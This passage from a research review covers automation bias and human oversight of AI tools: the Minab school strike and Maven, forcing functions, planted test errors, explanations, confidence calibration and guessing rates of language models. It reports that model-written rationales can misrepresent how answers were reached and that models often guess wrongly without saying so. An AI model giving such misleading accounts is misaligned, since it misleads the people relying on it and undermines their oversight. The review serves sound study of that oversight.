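The role of AI in a more recent military disaster is still disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though counts vary slightly. The US military was using Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to help it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

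O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators reached similar conclusions, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

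Other accounts put the main failure before any AI was involved. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who said people had probably put the compound on a target list well before the war. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

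Retired general David Petraeus, quoted in EconoTimes, believes that a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, automation bias is still possible, because it is a failure by the human who decides. A legal duty of human oversight would not rule it out either. To establish automation bias, investigators would need to know what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and whether they would have approved the same target without the software's recommendation.

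If the database was wrong, reviewers could have checked Maven's output against it and found that the two agreed. A check helps only if it uses independent evidence, such as an internet search, which Albergotti reports could have revealed the school. AI may still have contributed by increasing the number of targets, leaving less time for such searches. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

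### Making people think first

One remedy is to make people think about a case before they can accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine in which steps such as checklists interrupt quick judgement. They asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

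Some participants worked without AI, and others saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Three other designs forced people to think first by making them decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

When the AI was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice immediately and 27% for those who used a forcing design. The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than a delay.

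Across all cases, however, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with immediate advice. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% as calculated from the averages. This drop is small enough to be uncertain, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65% with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time. Forcing would still be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

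Designs that forced people to think also got worse user ratings, though the difference was smaller than the paper's summary suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust (3.72 against 3.91) and less desire to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A designer who asked users which design they trusted most, and chose that one, could easily pick the design that let more errors through.

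Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, it raised the share of fully correct answers after wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for a difference between them is mixed.

These designs suit radiologists better than air traffic controllers. The 1992 conflict software displayed its advice for at most 24 seconds, so a 30-second delay would have lasted longer than the message. Controllers could instead decide before seeing the advice in cases that develop slowly, or in training.

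A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to direct physicians' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light colour for each recommendation and a score based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

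This remedy takes operators less effort than checking every case, but it may not work as well in ordinary use. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models often learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes on their own, in which case a green light would make wrong advice more convincing. The trial also can't separate the effect of closer attention from that of a useful second opinion.

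### Training on failures and planted errors

Operators can also practise with automation that fails. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). Rote drills teach crews to carry out a procedure quickly, but not to notice when the software is wrong. A simulator can show a crew a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile many times in a week, though they might never see one in service. The recommendation is sensible, but it came from an inquiry into what went wrong, not from a trial of the training.

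The effects of training may fade if the tool then works perfectly for months. One remedy is to plant test cases with known errors in routine work. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases and a hospital plants an error in one of every 50 cases, staff meet an error about once in 40 cases. Staff who check the tool's advice then find errors more often, and the hospital learns how many errors its staff catch.

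The system must withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it, which may be impossible when a controller has seconds to respond. Staff may learn to recognise artificial errors and still miss real ones, or they may distrust the tool because the planted errors make it seem less accurate than it is. A hospital can reduce these risks by using past cases, and by telling staff that it plants errors and how often the tool itself is wrong.

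The same method could show how carefully users of the coding agent check its permission requests, 97% of which they approve. The developer could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests and measure how often users approve them.

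## What explanations do to trust and to decisions

In most experiments, explanations of why an algorithm gave a particular output make people somewhat more willing to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Designers often add explanations to prevent both under-reliance and over-reliance. In theory, a doctor who sees the reasons behind a prediction should follow it when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad.

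### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a hospital tool predicts that a patient recovering from surgery has a serious infection. Its designers could explain the prediction in four ways:

- Feature attribution shows how much each input contributed. The screen might list fever and a fast heartbeat as the main reasons for the prediction, and normal blood pressure as a reason against it. On a scan or a text, it might highlight the most influential area or words.
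- A counterfactual shows a small change to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. For example, the tool would have predicted no infection if the patient's heart rate had been 90 instead of 118.
- Similar cases are past patients with comparable readings, such as five patients of whom four had an infection.
- A written rationale is a paragraph in which a language model argues for the prediction, for instance that fever and a fast heartbeat two days after an operation suggest an infected wound.

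Doctors can misread all of these explanations. Feature attributions often come from a separate method that only approximates how the model works. A counterfactual describes only what would change the model's prediction. For example, slowing a patient's heart with a drug would change the prediction without curing the infection.

An explanation can increase trust, help people tell right advice from wrong, or improve their decisions, and it can do any of these without the others. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 70 of them. The doctor follows the tool half the time, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, and so makes 50 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow all of the tool's advice more often, right or wrong, and the rate rises to 80%, the doctor makes 62 correct decisions. Decisions have improved,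 but the doctor is no better at spotting wrong advice. If the tool were right about only 30 of the patients, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 50 to 38.

### Explanations and trust

Explainability is linked to trust, but only weakly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between the two (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, anything below 0.3 is weak. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

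The average also combines very different results. Atf and Lewis report enough variation between studies that the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and almost 0.4 in another. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may be more likely to call it understandable.

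Findings from studies of clinicians are just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten such studies. Explanations raised trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians.

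In two of these studies, explanations affected trust and the quality of decisions differently. In one, doctors read X-rays with advice, which was sometimes explained by annotations on the image. The annotations made little difference to trust. Doctors who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them, though the improvement was only just statistically significant. Radiologists did not clearly benefit. In the other study, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations about chemotherapy when these came with explanations, but were no better at identifying the wrong ones.

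### Explanations and accuracy

The best summary of how explanations affect decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). It covers experiments in which people chose between set options, such as judging a review genuine or fake, and compares how often they were right.

People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), so a randomly chosen person with support would outperform one without it about 64% of the time. But this difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. People given both advice and explanations did better than people given the AI's advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). At that difference, a person with explanations would outperform one without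 them about 52.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in studies at high risk and 0.11 in those with some concerns. In studies at low risk, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

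When Haag removed five unusual results, the average hardly changed and most of the variation between studies disappeared. This suggests that the small average is not mainly the result of large benefits in some studies offsetting large harms in others.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The estimated benefit was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The estimates for the last two are imprecise, so one type could still be somewhat better than another. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. The meta-analysis measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations save time or help people learn.

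### Good reasons for wrong answers

Explanations can increase trust without improving decisions because a wrong answer may have a plausible explanation. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then concludes that the film was terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the words of praise. A reader who looks only at those words will probably accept the answer.

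An operator may also reject a right answer after noticing that the tool reached it for a bad reason. Even an operator who avoids this mistake has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

Early experiments on explanations did not reveal the first problem because the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, who could improve just by following it more often. In one experiment with hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

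In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants could earn a bonus on the reviews only by beating the AI's accuracy of 84%, so always following the AI would not earn the bonus. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

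On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either the AI or people alone. Adding an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, left them at 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

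Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. For the law school questions, the researchers adapted explanations of the right answers from a preparation book, then wrote equally fluent arguments for the wrong ones. This is a severe test because a real system might produce weaker arguments for its mistakes, although language models are good at producing arguments for either side.

The book reviews were an exception. There, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

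More persuasive explanations don't seem to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow an AI's predictions more often but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more, which would be a serious problem in a control room.

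### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that most experiments had used explanations that took too much work to check. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. They argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI after weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

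A simplified version of the argument shows how this works. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in ten, and accepting a wrong answer costs the equivalent of 60 minutes' work. Accepting every answer then costs 6 minutes per case on average. Checking the explanation costs the time to read it, plus the time to redo the task in the one case in ten where the answer is wrong. If checking catches every error, the average costs in minutes are:

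| Case | Accept the answer | Check the explanation | Do the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-minute task, 2 minutes to check | 6 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 10-minute task, 2 minutes to check | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 10-minute task, 8 minutes to check | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| The same, but errors cost twice as much | 12 | 9 | 10 |

On the 4-minute task, a person without an explanation would do the work alone, so an explanation saves time but prevents no errors. On the 10-minute task, the same person would accept the AI's answer. They would instead check an explanation if that took two minutes, but not if it took eight, unless errors had more serious consequences.

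Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with a total of 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, and easier explanations reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. So people don't inevitably over-rely on an AI that explains its answers, though mazes are unusually well suited to checking because a highlighted path either reaches the exit or runs into a wall.

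Fok and Weld's central claim is that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to computer science problems that take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Even in a maze, the explanation has limits. If the path it gives runs into a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. A path to one exit also proves little about which of three exits is nearest; the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

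Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier research. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those cases, people did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the five successes, a quiz experiment, is also in doubt. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a failure because the AI alone outperformed top players.

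The condition is still a useful guide for operational tools. A controller can check a proposed turn if the display shows where both aircraft will go. A doctor can check a predicted infection if the explanation points to an overlooked blood test, though the test may not be conclusive. But no explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will be arrested again, because the arrest hasn't happened yet. An explanation could still reveal an obvious flaw in the prediction, such as an error in the defendant's criminal record.

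Recent results suggest that language models can sometimes write explanations that people can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only its answers, 55.5% with explanations by experts and 72.5% with explanations by a language model. With the language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates of any group.

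This result is a counterexample to the finding by Bansal and colleagues on the same kind of question. Logic questions suit checking because a reader can follow the argument and look for a gap. But the paper's statistics imply that fewer than 100 people took part across all four groups, and people still accepted or failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

Researchers can also train a model to write explanations based on how people respond to them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Without help, they were right about half the time. With five ordinary kinds of explanation, they recognised fewer than half of the AI-written texts. The researchers then collected people's decisions, built a simulator of them and used it to train a model to write explanations. With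 the model's explanations, people recognised 60.8% of the AI-written texts and 66.7% of the human ones.

A language model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time with untrained explanations that barely helped people. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text. A company that tested its explanations only on other models could therefore greatly overestimate how much they would help its staff.

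### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give an explanation with their answer, and sometimes links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested these features separately with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

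The last two columns of the table below show the accuracy these results would imply if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 48% | 72% |
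| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Sources alone gave the best results at the AI's accuracy in the experiment, but an explanation with sources would do better if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate AI in the same way, but they might check it less.

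People clicked on at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases that had them, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so some of this difference may not be due to the sources. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which an operator can't take for granted.

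Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers, but not much. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

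People look at evidence much more often when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two documents of evidence in the same window, using a button instead of a link. They could use the AI's verdict or say that it needed more research. One group saw a written rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

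Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation changed this significantly. But explanations did reduce checking. About 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim, with 83% doing so in the group without explanations and 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Some participants probably treated the explanation as a summary that made the documents unnecessary.

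The results suggest that easy access to evidence can protect people from the persuasive effect of explanations. They don't prove it, because every participant had access to the evidence. Participants could also ask for more research without penalty, whereas a doctor who does so may delay treatment.

Participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the people most likely to over-rely on a tool may be the least likely to open the evidence that would help them catch its errors.

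### Explaining only when trust is low

If explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, a designer could show explanations only to people who trust the tool too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

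Trust predicted whether doctors accepted a diagnosis. Doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The researchers then showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when trust was below 5. In those moments, under-reliance fell by 13 to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and final decisions became 10 to 19% more accurate. When trust was above 8, they showed reasons the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20%. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

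The approach fits the rest of the evidence because it uses an explanation's persuasive effect where it is most likely to help. But the samples were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each group. People had to wait 15 seconds after the supporting explanation appeared, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. A forced pause without any explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

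The method would be harder to use at work because the researchers could not reliably estimate trust from people's behaviour, so operators would have to keep rating their trust. The participants also learned the right answer after each decision, which most operators don't. Low trust can also be justified. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI only 71%, so a better-than-average doctor had good reason to be sceptical. A tool that responded to every doubt with a more persuasive argument could eventually talk an expert out of a correct judgement.

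### Whether a rationale shows how the answer came about

A language model's written rationale supports its answer but does not reliably show how the model reached it. Atf and Lewis cite research by Miles Turpin which found that even step-by-step reasoning written before the answer can misrepresent the reasons for it.

The experiments show how easily explanations can be generated separately from the answers they support. To get explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Srinivasan and Thomason had a language model write an explanation for every possible answer, then used a partly random procedure to choose which answer their simulated AI would give. The explanations could not have described how the AI decided, but they influenced doctors.

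Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions and links to sources encouraged this belief. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected it.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful, meaning true to how the model worked. For example, if an explanation mentions a positive blood test, the doctor can look up the result, which is evidence of infection whether or not the model used it.

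Faithfulness matters more when operators use explanations to learn what a tool can do. Suppose conflict software has no weather data, but a language model generates a justification for each turn the software recommends, and one justification is that the turn will keep the aircraft clear of a storm. The controller could check this against a weather display and find it true, but might also conclude that the software uses weather data, and so follow its next recommendation even if that turn leads into a storm.

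## What happens when the algorithm shows its uncertainty

A tool can show how likely its answer is to be right instead of explaining the answer. If a hospital tool displays "infection, 90%", a doctor might follow it, but investigate further if the figure is 60%. This helps only if the figures are accurate and the doctor can do better than the tool when the figure is low.

### Confidence calibration

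If a tool has good confidence calibration, about 90 of every 100 predictions it marks as 90% likely are right. Researchers often measure how far a tool falls short of this by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins with similar stated confidence and calculate:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average stated confidence in the bin|

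Suppose a tool reports 90% confidence on 100 cases and is right on 70 of them, and reports 60% confidence on 300 cases and is right on 180. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 100/400 × 0.2, or 0.05. Even an ECE this small can matter, because all of the error falls on the cases where operators are most likely to follow the tool without checking.

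Suppose a tool marks 100 cases as 90% certain but is right on only 70 of them, while an operator working alone would be right on 80. An operator who believes the label and always follows the tool gets 70 right, ten fewer than they would have alone. If the label had been 70%, an operator who knew their own accuracy would have kept their own answers.

Correcting the label can't raise the operator's score above 80, because all 100 cases would show the same confidence figure. To do better, the operator needs a tool whose confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, a property called discrimination. A tool that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the operator decide which answers to reject. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence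 than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the tool's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Better trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the algorithm was right 75% of the time. Showing people the algorithm's confidence scores improved their trust calibration, meaning they were more willing to follow the algorithm when its confidence was high than when it was low. But the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate, because people did badly on the same cases as the algorithm.

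An invented example with the same averages shows why this matters. Suppose the algorithm is right on 45 of 50 cases marked 90% and on 30 of 50 marked 60%. A person who would get 40 right in the first group and 25 in the second should follow the algorithm every time, for 75 correct decisions, and gains nothing from the confidence scores. A person who would get 25 right in the first group and 40 in the second is just as accurate overall, but could follow the algorithm on the first group and their own judgement on the second, for 85 correct decisions.

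Confidence scores therefore help most when people know things the algorithm does not. A doctor who has examined the patient may know such things, but someone guessing a stranger's income from a few details probably doesn't.

People may also pay less attention to confidence scores than designers expect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which the confidence attached to each prediction had little effect on trust, while the model's stated overall accuracy and the accuracy people observed had a larger effect. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers.

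Some research suggests that overstating an AI's confidence can improve people's final decisions. This could happen if people otherwise gave good advice too little weight. But overstating confidence would also make wrong advice harder to reject, and it might stop working once operators learned to discount the stated confidence.

### Learning to correct an overconfident tool

People can quickly learn to discount an AI's confidence scores if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Each person did this 50 times, with an AI that was right half the time.

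One group worked with an overconfident AI and had to learn that its answers were probably wrong when its confidence was below 75%. The group's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI that was not overconfident. Another group had an AI that was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. That group's accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of its members did not get above 60% in the later trials.

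Li and Steyvers modelled how people converted the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy:

log-odds of estimated accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). The term b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. With these values, a person reads a stated confidence of 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. New users may therefore trust an AI too much when its confidence is low. In the model, each surprising result changes b and w.

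Real tools are harder to learn from than the one in this experiment, where an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time by the confidence score alone. Many operators also never find out whether an answer was right. Still, the results suggest that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. An operator with feedback, or a designer with past records, can learn that answers given 90% confidence are right 70% of the time. Relabelling the scores to match doesn't improve discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

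### Confidence and hedging in language models

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words, and designers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. They can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared these methods on a puzzle in which an AI chose pieces based on a person's descriptions.

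The model's own probabilities gave an average confidence of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE), here the gap between those two figures, was 0.44. When the researchers asked the model to divide its belief among the possible pieces, the ECE fell to 0.15, but its confidence was still a weak guide to which answers were right (AUROC 0.65).

The researchers then tested whether verbal hedges (phrases that express doubt) help people notice mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded moves and asked how they would respond. When people saw the AI's original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of wrong moves. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

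In that version, however, the researchers had placed the hedges knowing which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people still deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions, and the hedges could do more harm than good. That uncertainty measure had an AUROC of only about 0.55, so many hedges were misplaced.

### Uncertain words, steps and answers

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single uncertainty score may not show which part needs checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Depending on their group, participants saw no uncertainty information,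 one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

Shading words to show the model's uncertainty increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same whether the model was right or wrong, so the shading did not help people tell the difference. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because a model may give a low probability to a correct but unusual word and a high probability to a wrong dose.

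Showing uncertainty scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on links to sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. Some may have treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence, much as people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

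None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Each display also used a different method to estimate uncertainty and a different visual format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Still, it gives designers little reason to expect that showing uncertainty in more detail will make people more careful.

### Telling people about known limits

Designers can also warn people about a tool's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 members of the UK public, who rated an AI's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Some people saw no example predictions in their introduction. Others saw one confident and one unconfident prediction, and another group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly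 change the result.

The group that learned about this weakness trusted the predictions about 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the group that saw no examples. But the warning may not be the cause, because this group had also seen the two examples. Its trust was only about 2 points higher than that of people who saw the same examples without the warning, and this difference was not statistically significant. On a general trust questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly once the researchers accounted for people's existing attitudes.

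The experiment therefore found no sign that disclosing a limit destroys trust, which is useful evidence for designers tempted to hide one. It doesn't show that disclosure improves people's decisions, because participants rated predictions and did not have to act on them.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that which predictions people saw mattered much more than the introduction. That conclusion depends partly on how they measured calibration. They subtracted the AI's performance on each set of cases from people's trust, so the result would vary between sets even if trust did not. For trust itself, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

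People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Unlike the people who watched the dots, they did not find out the correct answer after each case, so they had little to learn from.

### How often language models guess

A model can also signal uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a model's hallucination rate as:

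Wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The guessing rate is different from the share of all answers that are wrong. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

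The table shows approximate results for four models on 100 of the test's questions each, calculated from their accuracy, guessing rates and net scores. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of full answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
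| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |

A low guessing rate helps operators see which questions need more research. With Carbon, a doctor would know which 37 questions these were, and only about one in 14 of the full answers would be wrong. With Opus 5.5, about one in five would be wrong, and the doctor would have no way to distinguish them from the rest.

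The rate is a poor measure on its own, because a model that never answered would score 0%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Fable 5.2 guesses at a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly.

Which model is best also depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose staff need 5 minutes to look up each missing answer and lose an hour to each wrong one. They would then spend about 8 hours per 100 questions on these problems with Carbon and almost 13 with Fable 5.2. If each wrong answer took only 15 minutes, they would spend slightly less time with Fable 5.2. When a wrong answer takes an hour, a model should answer only if it is at least 92% likely to be right. The test's net score sets a much lower threshold. One right answer cancels one wrong one, so any guess with a better than even chance of being right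 improves the score on average.

Models have improved on this test. When it launched, all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The low rates for the two Gemini models suggest that when a language model declines to answer, that can now be worth showing to users. But the test covers factual recall, so a hospital would still need to check how a model behaves on its own patients' records.

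### Choosing a signal

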